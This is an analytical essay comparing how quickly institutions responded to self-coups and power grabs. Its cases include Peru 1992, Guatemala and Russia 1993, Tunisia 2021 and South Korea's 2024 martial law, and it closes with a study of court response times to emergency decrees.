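Ryback argues that none of this was inevitable. The Nazis lost two million votes in November 1932, and Hitler was close to despair that December. On the morning of his appointment, he quarrelled with Hugenberg outside the president's office for so long that, according to Meissner, Hindenburg would have left if they had gone on a few more minutes. Ryback writes that history might have turned out differently if the previous chancellor had lasted another six months, if Hindenburg had used his powers more wisely, or if moderate conservatives in the Reichstag had voted another way.

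Other historians stress how little of parliamentary government was left to destroy. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 but only 5 in 1932, while emergency decrees rose from 5 to 60. Morsey argues that this, together with the decrees and enabling acts of the early 1920s, had accustomed Germans to a parliament with little role. He also stresses that Hindenburg signed 20 more emergency decrees in the first two months after Hitler's appointment. Ryback does not really answer the longer-term argument. The New York Review of Books noted that his earlier book, on the six months before Hitler took office, does not discuss other historians' interpretations.

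The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different things. Chance explains well why Hitler, rather than another politician, was chancellor in February 1933. The habit of ruling by decree explains why the office was so dangerous in his hands. A single decree could suspend civil liberties in less than a day, and Papen had already used one to remove Prussia's state government.

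A different vote on 23 March is the weakest of Ryback's three possibilities. Reinhold Maier, who led one of the small parties that voted yes, told an inquiry in 1947 that events would have gone the same way without the act. He had an obvious interest in believing that, but two Social Democrats who had not voted for the act, Fritz Ulrich and Erich Roßmann, told the same inquiry that it had neither strengthened nor restrained Hitler's power. Ulrich thought that a defeat would only have made the violence more open. That might have mattered to judges and officers who cared about legality, but it is hard to be confident, given what they had already accepted.

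Hindenburg's role is the better evidence that events could have gone differently. He had 549 days in which he could have dismissed Hitler without a two-thirds majority, a court hearing or a sitting parliament.

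## Self-coups, from Peru in 1992 to Tunisia in 2021

Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in April 1992, and Jorge Serrano in Guatemala, Boris Yeltsin in Russia and Kais Saied in Tunisia later made similar moves. Only Serrano failed. In all four countries judges or members of parliament tried to stop the president, whereas in Germany Hindenburg never tried to dismiss Hitler. These four cases are therefore more useful than Germany for understanding why a response works.

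These self-coups are not fully independent of one another. *The Dilemmas of Democratization in the Andes* (Cameron, 2022) describes Fujimori's self-coup as a template for Yeltsin and Serrano. Guatemala's judges had presumably followed events in Peru, which may be one reason they recognised Serrano's move as a self-coup so quickly.

### Peru, 1992

Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 but never controlled Congress, and he faced an economic crisis and an insurgency. On 5 April 1992 he closed Congress, suspended the constitution, dismissed the country's top judges and declared emergency rule. According to *Presidential Coups d'État and Regime Change* (Cameron, 1998), the armed forces as an institution backed him and the public rallied behind him.

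No court stopped Fujimori, because he had dismissed the judges who might have done it. Members of the closed Congress met elsewhere, and on 21 April they swore in his first vice-president, Máximo San Román, as a rival president. San Román had a constitutional claim to the office but controlled no soldiers or ministries, and Fujimori stayed in power.

Under pressure from abroad, including from the Organization of American States, Fujimori agreed to the election of a new Congress in November 1992, seven months after the coup. Cameron defines a self-coup partly by the president's later use of referendums and new elections to ratify wider powers. By that definition, the election helped to complete the seizure, even though it also looks like a late, partial success for the response. The new Congress drafted a constitution with a stronger presidency, which voters ratified in October 1993. They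 re-elected Fujimori in 1995, as Cameron's article *Self-Coups* (1998) recounts.

Fujimori fell in November 2000, more than eight years after the broadcast. Cameron attributes his fall to egregious abuses of power by Fujimori and his security apparatus. The response to the self-coup had failed, and it would be misleading to record a response time of eight years, because nobody was enforcing the decisions of the 1992 Congress when he fell.

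### Guatemala, 1993

Serrano also lacked a majority in Congress. According to Cameron, Serrano used discretionary spending to win votes there, until members began threatening to impeach him unless he met ever larger demands. On 25 May 1993 he issued a decree, "Temporary Rules of Government", that dissolved Congress, gave him its powers and suspended individual rights. It also removed the judges of the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court, the attorney general and the human rights ombudsman.

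The Constitutional Court declared the decree unconstitutional the same day. Nobody had brought a case, so the judges acted on their own initiative, relying on their duty to defend the constitutional order. The ruling, which Larios Hernández describes as short in *The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy* (2020), held that the president could neither dissolve Congress nor dismiss serving judges, so the judges who signed it were still in office.

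The judges could act within hours partly because Guatemala's 1985 constitution had given them permanent posts. The country's earlier constitutional tribunal met only when a case arose and borrowed its members from other courts, so somebody would have had to assemble it before it could act.

Getting the ruling obeyed took much longer. Amnesty International (1993) relayed reports that press information would go through the president's public relations office, so the judges could not count on people hearing about their decision. In a second order, they told the interior and defence ministers to help publish the ruling in the official newspaper and required Serrano to stop violating the constitution. Three days after the decree, the International Commission of Jurists' *The collapse of Constitutional order in Guatemala* (1993) still listed the dissolution of the Constitutional Court among his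 measures.

By then the electoral board was refusing to organise the new elections Serrano had called, protesters were filling the streets, business leaders had turned against him, and the United States and the European Community had imposed economic sanctions. The army supported Serrano at first but then split. On 31 May the defence minister announced that Serrano had stepped down in accordance with the court's decision. GlobalSecurity.org's page *1993* dates the dismissal to 1 June. Congress then chose a new president, Ramiro de León Carpio, the ombudsman whom Serrano had tried to dismiss.

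The response took six or seven days. The judges noticed, convened and decided in less than a day, and getting soldiers and officials to obey took the rest of the time.

### Russia, 1993

Yeltsin had been fighting the Russian parliament for more than a year over economic reform and presidential powers. By early September 1993 he had decided to dissolve it, according to *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies. He used planned visits to two elite army divisions to judge the officers' mood, without telling them why he was there. On 17 September his defence, interior and security ministers asked him to wait, because the leaders of parliament had heard about the plan. He put it off by two days, to 21 September. His opponents therefore had at least four days' warning, which institutions facing a self-coup rarely get.

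Yeltsin announced the dissolution of parliament on television at 20:00 on 21 September. The Constitutional Court met at about 22:00, although he had asked it in the decree to stop meeting. It ruled by nine votes to four that the decree and the speech violated the constitution and were grounds for removing him from office. The Moscow Times' *Crisis Chronology* lists the ruling under 22 September, but the Court dated it 21 September (Constitutional Court of the Russian Federation, 1993).

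Gazier (2016), in *La Cour constitutionnelle de la Fédération de Russie*, used an incomplete transcript of the meeting to show that the judges ruled this quickly by not notifying or hearing the parties and by giving only about ten lines of reasons. Those who supported the ruling said the emergency justified this. The four dissenters conceded that, strictly speaking, the decree went beyond the constitution, but argued that the president had to break a deadlock.

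Removing Yeltsin was legally harder than condemning his decree. Under one article of the constitution, a president who used his powers to dissolve an elected body lost them immediately, but the article set out no procedure. Another article did, but parliament had to start the process and had not yet officially done so. The court's chairman, Valery Zorkin, insisted on citing both. Four of the nine judges in the majority objected to citing the first and gave way only in a second vote. Parliament then used that same article to replace Yeltsin with his vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, which left Russia with two men claiming to be president.

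On 22 September the leaders of the defence ministry resolved unanimously to stay neutral. In a survey three days later, 62% of urban residents and 80% of the servicemen in the sample wanted the army to keep out of the conflict. But the interior ministry, which had its own troops, sided with Yeltsin. The authorities cut off the parliament's electricity on 25 September, and the ministry sealed off the building on 28 September. The army's neutrality meant that it would neither storm the parliament nor remove Yeltsin from the Kremlin, which in effect favoured Yeltsin because he still had the government and the police.

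Zorkin tried to mediate. He proposed holding early elections for both president and parliament and cancelling everything both sides had done since 21 September. On 27 September, Yeltsin rejected simultaneous elections.

The stalemate ended on 3 October, when supporters of parliament broke through the police cordon, stormed the mayor's office and attacked the Ostankino television centre. Yeltsin repeatedly telephoned the defence minister, Pavel Grachev, but the promised troops did not come. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Grachev recalled that Yeltsin came to the ministry at about three in the morning and asked him to take the parliament building. Grachev replied, "Give me a written order, and I am ready to execute it." By Grachev's account, Yeltsin promised one but never produced it, and two hours later hinted on the telephone that a spoken order would have to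 do.

Troops stormed the building just before 10:00 on 4 October, and the resistance leaders surrendered after 18:00, according to The Moscow Times' *My Eyewitness Account of White House Attack* (2013). The fighting on 3 and 4 October killed an estimated 193 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Shuts Down Russia's Highest Court*. Yeltsin's staff forced Zorkin to resign on 6 October, and Yeltsin suspended the court the next day. Yeltsin's chief of staff later said that he had held a decree abolishing the court and could tear it up only in exchange for Zorkin's resignation.

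Russia got a constitutional court again, but it was weaker. The president now nominated the judges, and the court's chairman lost the power to suspend a contested measure in an emergency. Gazier finds that since 1995 the new court has been very cautious about anything that concerns the president.

Riddle's *The Just and the Guilty* blames parliament and the Constitutional Court, as well as Yeltsin, for the bloodshed. Zorkin had openly taken parliament's side for months, and one of the dissenting judges later called the ruling the legal foundation for everything that followed. A judge from the majority replied that this greatly exaggerates the court's role. The majority judge's view seems more plausible, since the judges did not control the crowds or the tanks. But the ruling did encourage parliament to name a rival president, though it gave him no means of taking office.

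### Tunisia, 2021

On 25 July 2021 Saied dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament for 30 days and lifted its members' immunity. Crowds celebrated in the capital that night, and soldiers stopped the speaker from entering the parliament building. Saied relied on Article 80 of the 2014 constitution, which allowed the president to take exceptional measures against an imminent danger to the country.

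As a safeguard, Article 80 also let the speaker or 30 members of parliament ask the Constitutional Court, after 30 days, whether the danger still existed. The court had 15 days to answer, so a ruling could have come by 8 September. But the court did not exist, because every attempt to choose its judges had failed since Tunisia passed the law creating it in December 2015.

On 24 August 2021, the day members of parliament could have applied to the Constitutional Court, Saied extended the suspension until further notice. On 22 September he set aside most of the constitution, gave himself the power to rule by decree, and barred court challenges to his decrees. In March 2022 a majority of the suspended members met online and voted to cancel his measures, and he dissolved parliament the same day. His new constitution was approved in a referendum on 25 July 2022, exactly a year after the suspension,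 although most of the electorate did not vote.

Ibrahim Belguith, a Tunisian lawyer, took the matter to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints against the African states that accept its jurisdiction. The judgment, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Ibrahim Ben Mohamed Ben Ibrahim Belguith v. Republic of Tunisia* (2022), records when each step happened:

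| Step | Date | Days since 25 July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Belguith files the case and asks for an interim order | 21 October 2021 | 88 |
| The court sends the papers to Tunisia | 10 November 2021 | 108 |
| Tunisia answers the main complaint | 16 February 2022 | 206 |
| The court postpones the interim order to the final judgment | 24 March 2022 | 242 |
| Judgment | 22 September 2022 | 424 |

Tunisia had 15 days to respond to the request for an interim order and never did. The court could presumably have ruled on the request in late November 2021, about four months after the suspension. Instead, the judges postponed the decision, which made the request pointless, and declared it moot the following September.

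Tunisia objected that Belguith should have gone to its own courts first, but did not name one that could have heard him. Without a Constitutional Court, nobody in Tunisia could annul Saied's decrees, and the African judges held that the court's absence had violated Belguith's right to be heard. They also noted that Article 80 required the president to inform the head of the Constitutional Court before acting. Saied could not have done so, which was one of the reasons they found that he had issued his decrees without following the legal procedure.

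The judges of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ordered Tunisia to repeal the decrees, return to constitutional democracy and set up the Constitutional Court, all within two years. The International Commission of Jurists' *L'arrêt de la Cour africaine des droits de l'homme et des peuples* (2023) called the judgment a clear reprimand. But in a later judgment the African Court had to repeat the order to set up the Constitutional Court, this time "immediately and without further delay".

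### The four cases compared

The days in this table count from the first public act.

| Time to record | Peru | Guatemala | Russia | Tunisia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public act | Broadcast, 5 April 1992 | Decree, 25 May 1993 | Broadcast, 21 September 1993 | Suspension of parliament, 25 July 2021 |
| First official countermeasure | Members of Congress meet elsewhere, within days | Court takes up the decree, same day | Court meets, about two hours later | Speaker tries to enter parliament, within hours |
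| Binding decision | Members swear in a rival president, day 16 | Court ruling, same day | Court ruling, same night | Parliament's online vote, day 248; African Court's judgment, day 424 |
| Compliance | None | Day 6 or 7 | None | None |
| Point of no return | Probably the first night | Never reached | Day 13 | Probably between the first night and day 59 |

Only Guatemala had a positive margin, but its size is unknown, as is the size of Peru's margin in 2022. In Russia, the ruling came almost 13 days before troops stormed parliament, so there was plenty of time to enforce the ruling.

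The dates for the point of no return in Peru and Tunisia are the least certain, because they are based on soldiers siding with the president from the start. Guatemala's army also supported Serrano at first, and the same reasoning on 26 May 1993 would have led to the wrong conclusion that he had already won. The point of no return might therefore have come later in Peru and Tunisia if more people had refused to cooperate.

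When institutions fail to stop a power grab, the damage can last. Qi found that democracy scores typically recover within two years of an ordinary coup, but are still lower two years after a leader unconstitutionally extends their time in office. Qi's definition excludes many self-coups, but recovery is presumably harder whenever a president has disabled the courts and parliament.

### Why only Serrano failed

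A fast ruling was not enough to stop a self-coup. The two courts that managed to rule both did so within hours, but Guatemala's judges succeeded and Russia's failed. The same Russian court had ruled more slowly six months earlier, with a better result. On 20 March 1993 Yeltsin announced on television that he would rule by decree. The judges ruled against him on 23 March after an all-night session, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported, and Zorkin helped to defuse the crisis. The delay did not cause the better result, but the episode suggests that a court can sometimes take a few days if the president is not yet ready to use force. Peru and Tunisia provide no evidence on speed, because no national court ruled in either country.

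A court can help against a self-coup only if it exists and keeps working after the president declares it closed. Tunisia is the clearest case of a missing court. The absence of a court only partly explains Peru, which had courts until Fujimori dismissed the judges. Serrano tried to dismiss Guatemala's judges too, but they ruled before he could stop them. It does not explain Russia, where a functioning court ruled immediately but nobody enforced the ruling.

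A Tunisian court might still have made a difference. Saied claimed to be acting under the constitution, and a ruling that Article 80 did not allow his measures would have made that claim harder to sustain. He might have ignored the ruling, since the army and much of the public supported him. But judges, civil servants and officers would have had to choose between him and the court in September 2021, before he set aside most of the constitution.

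Popularity fits the outcomes better. Fujimori and Saied had broad support when they acted, and Serrano did not. Russia is less clear. In the referendum of April 1993, 63.7% of those who voted wanted early parliamentary elections, but they made up only 43.1% of registered voters, and the Constitutional Court had ruled that the second figure was the one that counted. After the assault, Yeltsin's party won just 15% of the vote in December, and his constitution barely passed, according to the National Security Archive (2023). He was popular enough to win, but hardly a national hero. Popularity also poses an awkward problem for anyone designing safeguards, which Cameron puts as a question: "What safeguards democracy when the demos allows its own voice to be silenced?" (The demos is the people.)

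Foreign support followed a similar pattern, at least in Russia and Guatemala. President Bill Clinton telephoned Yeltsin right after the September broadcast to offer full support, and called again on 5 October to congratulate him. Serrano faced sanctions within days. Foreign pressure on Fujimori led to a new election but did not remove him.

The army's choice is the only explanation that fits all four cases neatly. Soldiers backed Fujimori and Saied, abandoned Serrano, and eventually attacked parliament for Yeltsin. This agrees with what Pion-Berlin and colleagues found in their nine cases. But a president whom the army refuses to obey has more or less lost already, so this explanation comes close to restating the result. Asking why the generals chose as they did is more useful.

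Public opinion probably influenced the generals. On the night of 3 October, Yeltsin's ally Yegor Gaidar appealed on television for supporters to take to the streets, mainly to convince the army that Yeltsin had popular backing. In Guatemala, the army changed sides while protests were growing. If generals tend to favor the side with more public support, popularity and the army's choice are partly the same explanation, and four cases are far too few to separate them.

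The opposition's conduct also mattered. The Los Angeles Times' *Eruption of Violence Points Up Disarray at the Kremlin* identified two decisions that weakened the Russian army's neutrality. Rutskoi appointed his own defence minister, which the generals saw as an attempt to divide their loyalty, and his side attacked the television centre, which let the generals support Yeltsin in the name of public order. Serrano's opponents gave the army no similar excuse to support him.

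The two courts also asked different things of the army. Guatemala's judges told the defence minister to help publish a ruling, a specific and fairly modest task, so he could present withdrawing his support for Serrano as obedience to the court. Russia's judges declared that there were grounds to remove the president but gave no instructions to any minister or commander. A clear instruction might not have changed the outcome in Moscow, where several generals sympathised with parliament but few officers joined it. Grachev wanted legal cover and asked for a written order before attacking, but he attacked anyway when Yeltsin failed to provide one.

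## Seizures stopped within hours or days

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that an army can change sides as suddenly as Guatemala's did because officers mostly want to be on the winning side. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Few officers want to fight their own army, so each tries to guess which side the others will join. This differs from how people often think of a coup, as a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins.

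In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, explains how a small minority can take over a country. If two-thirds of an army supports the government and all of them know it, the remaining third cannot win. But if the loyal soldiers are unsure of each other, a tenth of the army may be enough. The plotters seize the main buildings, silence the senior commanders and announce on the radio that the army is behind them. Loyal officers hear nobody object, conclude that the others have joined the coup, and keep quiet too. Generals can sometimes do this in a single meeting if they announce that everyone present has agreed and nobody objects.

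If Singh is right, a fast response has to publicly oppose the seizure before loyal officers draw that conclusion, but it does not need superior firepower. A credible public refusal shows each officer that he would not be resisting alone, so it may matter even if it has no legal force.

The theory leaves out differences between countries and between kinds of coup. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues that game theory has to start from a country's social context, because a country where bloodless coups are normal differs from one where a coup is a complete break with the past, as in Chile in 1973. Singh wrote about coups by soldiers, whereas in a self-coup the orders come down the usual chain of command, so officers start out expecting each other to obey.

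### Seoul, 3 and 4 December 2024

South Korea's conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced a National Assembly in which the opposition held 192 of the 300 seats. At 22:29 on 3 December 2024, he declared the country's first martial law since 1979 in a televised address. A military proclamation banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under army control.

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution let the Assembly end martial law quickly. The president must lift it if a majority of all members asks, as Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law* explains. That required 151 votes, but no court hearing or vote in a second chamber. The Assembly was also already in regular session, so it didn't have to call an extraordinary one, which would normally have needed at least a day's notice.

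The Associated Press timeline in Newsday, The Korea Times' *Timeline* and the helicopter radio transcripts in Kang and Kim (2026), in *On the day martial law was declared*, give most of these times:

| Time | At the Assembly | Soldiers and police |
|---|---|---|
| 22:29 | | Yoon's broadcast |
| 22:50 | | Police close the gates |
| 22:59 to 23:11 | | Helicopters wait for clearance to enter Seoul |
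| About 23:00 | Speaker calls members to a vote | |
| 23:48 | | First helicopters land |
| About midnight | More than 150 members have arrived | |
| 0:32 | | Soldiers break a window and enter |
| 0:35 | Speaker reaches the chamber | |
| 0:47 | Speaker opens the sitting | |
| 1:02 | Members vote 190 to 0 to end martial law | |
| 1:06 | | Soldiers cut the power in the basement |
| 1:14 | | A helicopter lands with more troops |
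| 4:27 | | Yoon announces that he is lifting martial law |

The members first had to get past the police. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his drive to the Assembly for nearly 23 minutes, asking citizens to come and help, and then climbed a fence to get in (Rising and Kim, 2024, *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*). The speaker, Woo Won-shik, 67, also climbed a fence. Thousands of people came. Protesters lifted one member over a fence, and staff blocked the doors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers (To Vima, *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law*).

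Inside, members shouted at Woo to hurry. He made them wait because he thought Yoon might dismiss the vote on a technicality if they skipped a step. This delayed the vote by about a quarter of an hour, which did little harm only because the soldiers did not reach the chamber. Peru's Congress took the opposite risk in 2022, skipping steps to vote sooner.

South Korea's Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had ordered special forces, among others, to force their way in and remove the National Assembly members (The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). With 190 members present, the soldiers would have had to remove 40 to defeat the motion to lift martial law. A brigade commander testified that his superior passed the order on between 0:50 and 1:00 and told him to cut the electricity if necessary (The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st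 Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). The members were voting electronically, and the opposition said that cutting power to the whole building a little earlier would have prevented the vote (The Asia Business Daily's *Opposition*, 2025). That may be too strong, since members could have voted by standing up, but darkness would have helped the soldiers.

More troops were also on the way. The helicopter that landed at 1:14 was bringing a second load, and a lawmaker quoted in The Asia Business Daily said there was a plan to bring two more airborne units from the south-west on 4 December. Delay favoured Yoon, and a vote at three in the morning might have failed.

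### Why the soldiers were slow

Poor preparation is part of the explanation. The airborne units arrived 48 minutes later than ordered, the same lawmaker said, because one unit had assumed that the deployment would be cancelled. The helicopters lost 12 minutes waiting for permission to enter Seoul's airspace, and one crew forgot its flight log. Yoon had surprised much of his own army as well as his opponents. Telling few people in advance gives a plotter's opponents less warning, but it also leaves the plotter's own forces less prepared.

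It is harder to establish how many officers deliberately refused, because most of the witnesses have a reason to play down what they did. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the Special Warfare Command, told lawmakers a week later that he had not carried out Yoon's order to drag them out, but the brigade commander said Kwak had passed the order on. Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defense Command, first said that Yoon had rebuked him by telephone for failing to bring the lawmakers out (The Korea Times, 2024). A year later he retracted his testimony about the order (Lokmat Times, *Ex-military commander recants testimony on Yoon's alleged order to arrest lawmakers*, 2025).

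The best-known refusal is now also in dispute. I-CONnect's *The professional duty to resist unlawful orders* counts Colonel Cho Sung-hyun among the "hidden heroes" of the night because he told his troops not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. Prosecutors have since indicted him for his part in the insurrection and deny that he refused orders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Herald Business reported that prosecutors have evidence he told units waiting at the bridge to leave their guns in the vehicles and take their batons.

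The Constitutional Court's phrase "passive performance of duties" is probably a safer description of what the soldiers and police did than "mass refusal". That behavior still fits Singh's theory fairly well. Soldiers who stall are waiting to see who wins. Once the vote made that clear, they began to leave within minutes, though nobody had overpowered them. But the theory does not explain the missed flight clearance, which had nothing to do with expectations about who would win.

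Woo's call came about half an hour after the broadcast. Getting enough members into the chamber and opening the sitting took another 107 minutes, and the decision took 15 more. The response took a little over two and a half hours if it ended when the troops began to withdraw, or six if it ended when Yoon gave in. The danger continued after the troops began to withdraw. An officer who overheard Yoon's calls to Lee testified that Yoon wanted the troops to keep trying even if the motion passed, and said he could declare martial law two or three more times (Asia News Network's *Former South korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*). Members stayed in the chamber and protesters stayed outside until he backed down.

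### Removing Yoon took four months

The vote ended martial law but left Yoon as president and commander-in-chief. Impeaching him required 200 votes, eight more than the opposition had. On 6 December the leader of Yoon's party, Han Dong-hoon, warned that Yoon might try martial law again. The next day all but three of the party's lawmakers boycotted the impeachment vote, and it failed. On 14 December the Assembly impeached Yoon by 204 votes to 85, which suspended his powers that evening.

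During those eleven days Yoon could still legally give orders to the army, but he had fewer people to carry them out. He replaced his defence minister on 5 December, prosecutors detained the former minister on 8 December, and police detained their own national chief on 11 December.

The Constitutional Court then took 111 days to decide whether to remove him, compared with 63 for the 2004 impeachment and 91 for the 2017 one, according to Hong in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. Removal required six votes, only eight of the nine seats were filled, and two judges were due to retire on 18 April. All eight voted to remove him on 4 April 2025, 122 days after the broadcast. Impeachment had already suspended him from office, which made the delay less dangerous. In the United States, an impeached president keeps his powers unless the Senate convicts him.

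Presidential guards blocked investigators from arresting him on 3 January 2025. Investigators finally arrested him on 15 January, 43 days after the broadcast.

The criminal cases against Yoon are continuing. On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Connor, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*, 2026). He appealed, prosecutors asked for the death penalty, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included bypassing his cabinet and resisting arrest, the first of his sentences to become final (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

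In another case, an appeal court found on 4 December 2026 that Yoon had approved a drone operation over North Korea around October 2024 to create conditions for martial law. The court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23, reading the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly than the lower court had, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). If the finding stands, the seizure was under way about two months before anyone in the Assembly could respond to it.

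### Berlin, Madrid and Moscow

In Seoul parliament itself gave the signal to resist. Three older seizures also collapsed within days, but there the signal came from elsewhere.

**Berlin, March 1920.** A naval brigade that the German government had ordered to disband marched into the capital before dawn on 13 March. Most of the generals would not use the army against it, so the government fled, first to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, declared himself chancellor. The Social Democrats and the trade unions called a general strike the same day. Trains and newspapers stopped, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up on 17 March. The generals had mostly waited, which would have helped Kapp if the rest of the state had kept working for him.

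**Madrid, February 1981.** At about 18:20 on 23 February, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards stormed Spain's lower house during a vote on a new prime minister and took the members and the cabinet hostage. In Valencia a general put tanks on the streets. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders, and at 1:14 a.m. he appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to uphold the constitution. After the broadcast, officers who had claimed to be acting for the king could hardly keep doing so. The tanks withdrew before morning, and Tejero surrendered around midday on 24 February. Historians still argue about whether the king's earlier contacts with one of the plotters had encouraged the coup.

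**Moscow, August 1991.** Early on 19 August a committee of senior Soviet officials announced that it was taking over from President Mikhail Gorbachev, whom it had confined to his holiday home in Crimea. The plotters sent tanks into Moscow but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Around midday he climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and declared the committee illegal. State television news showed part of the scene that evening. Crowds surrounded the parliament. Special forces commanders refused to storm the building on the night of 20 August, and the defence minister pulled the troops out the next day.

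| Case | Main public signal of resistance | Time from first public act to signal | Time until the seizure collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin 1920 | Call for a general strike | Same day | 4 days |
| Madrid 1981 | The king's broadcast | About 7 hours | About 18 hours |
| Moscow 1991 | Yeltsin's speech on the tank | About 6 hours | About 2 days |
| Seoul 2024 | The Assembly's vote | About 2.5 hours | 2.5 to 6 hours |

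All four of these seizures were stopped, so they cannot show how often an early signal works, but they suggest that its effect depends on who receives it. Spanish officers could obey the king as soon as they heard him. A strike needs days to make a country ungovernable, and mass unemployment like Germany's in 1933 would weaken it.

### Four things to check

A reader can look up much of what decides the first few hours.

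**Can parliament meet at night, or somewhere else?** The rules of procedure should give the notice period and the quorum, and say whether a vote counts if members hold it outside the usual building or online. The date of parliament's last unplanned night sitting also matters, because an untried rule may not work. In Seoul in 1980, soldiers with eight light armoured vehicles and four tanks occupied the National Assembly, kept members out by force and arrested politicians from both sides, according to The Asia Business Daily. In Madrid, the members were all in the chamber already, which made them easy to capture. A second meeting place helps only if somebody will carry out what members decide there, and the members of Peru's closed Congress who met elsewhere in 1992 had nobody to do so.

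A rule for convening parliament is nearly worthless in a self-coup if only the president can use it. Giving the speaker that power is better, but plotters can target the speaker. In Seoul the defence minister had soldiers trace Speaker Woo's location for a possible arrest, and in Tunisia soldiers stopped the speaker at the gates of parliament. The rules should therefore name deputies who can act at once, or let a fixed number of members call a sitting themselves. In Germany in February 1933, however, there was no sitting parliament to convene.

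Parliament needs a way to reach the public that does not depend on the mobile network and that the executive does not run. In South Korea, Woo and Lee both broadcast from their phones, and the army announced media controls but took no immediate steps to enforce them. A government that shut down the mobile network would remove that option. In Madrid, soldiers occupied the state television centre for part of the evening, and the king could not record his message until they had left. Guatemala's judges had no channel of their own and had to ask ministers to help publish their ruling.

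The most important check, and the hardest to make, is whom the troops at parliament's door obey. The law may say who commands the guards there and whether police must let members through during an emergency. In Seoul, the law was not clear enough to the police. Officers at their headquarters argued about whether to block the Assembly until one with legal training said that the military proclamation had legal effect and their chief told them to follow it, according to testimony in The Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*. The next day, the Assembly's secretary-general, Kim Min-ki, banned police and defence officials from the grounds (The Korea Times (2024)).

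Even a clear law does not determine what soldiers will do, and their past conduct is a poor guide. Special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building for the coup plotters in August 1991, but troops stormed it for Yeltsin in October 1993.

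## How quickly courts rule on emergency decrees and power grabs

South Korea's National Assembly could end martial law by its own vote. If a leader dissolves parliament, or rules by a decree that parliament cannot or will not repeal, a court is usually the next body able to respond within days.

A court's interim order, its final judgment and officials' compliance can come months apart. *Steel Seizure Case* recounts that on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the American steel mills to prevent a strike, and the owners sued immediately. The next day, one judge refused to intervene. On 29 April, 21 days after the seizure order, another judge, David Pine, ordered the government to give the mills back, but an appeals court suspended his order, according to Annenberg Classroom. The government kept the mills until the Supreme Court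 ruled against Truman on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure order.

The days in this table count from the date in the first column.

| Measure | Interim order | Final judgment | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US steel seizure, 8 April 1952 | Day 21, suspended a day later | Day 55 | Day 55 |
| Indian emergency, 25 June 1975 | None from the Supreme Court | Day 308, for the government | Not needed |
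| Sri Lankan dissolution, 9 November 2018 | Day 4 | Day 34 | Parliament meets on day 5, prime minister returns on day 37 |
| Suspension of the British Parliament, 28 August 2019 | Refused on day 2 | Day 27 | Day 28 |
| Dismissal of El Salvador's judges, 1 May 2021 | None | Same night | None |
| Pakistani dissolution, 3 April 2022 | None that froze it | Day 4 | Day 6 to 7 |
| US emergency tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Day 57, never in force | Day 324 | Within days of the judgment |

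### What sets the pace

Pakistan's Supreme Court ruled quickly in 2022 partly because it opened the case itself instead of waiting for someone to sue. On 3 April, the deputy speaker of the National Assembly threw out a no-confidence motion that Prime Minister Imran Khan was about to lose, and the president dissolved the assembly on Khan's advice. The court opened its case the same day. Four days later, five judges unanimously restored the assembly and ordered it to hold the vote. Guatemala's judges also acted on their own initiative in 1993. When a court can do this, plotters cannot keep it from hearing a case by intimidating the people who might sue. But the power also lets judges choose which political disputes to enter, and Pakistan has since restricted it after years of complaints about that.

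Most courts can rule only when someone sues, so it matters who may sue. Sri Lanka's President Maithripala Sirisena dissolved parliament on 9 November 2018 and called an election for January. Political parties and civil society groups filed 13 petitions, according to ISAS (2018), a research institute in Singapore. The Supreme Court of Sri Lanka's (2018) list of parties includes a member of the Election Commission, which would have had to run the election. The court heard the petitions over two days and then suspended the dissolution until 7 December, according to News 1st's *Interim order against dissolution of parliament* (2018). Parliament met the day after the order.

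The interim order took 18 days rather than four if the count starts on 26 October, when Sirisena dismissed the prime minister, Ranil Wickremesinghe, and appointed Mahinda Rajapaksa in his place. The order left Rajapaksa in office, and he stepped down only after the final judgment in December.

The British figure overstates the courts' speed for a different reason. On 28 August 2019 Queen Elizabeth, on Prime Minister Boris Johnson's advice, ordered a five-week prorogation, a suspension of Parliament between sessions, shortly before Britain was due to leave the European Union. Members of Parliament who feared this had already started a case in Scotland in July, so the plaintiffs had done what would otherwise have been the first few days of work.

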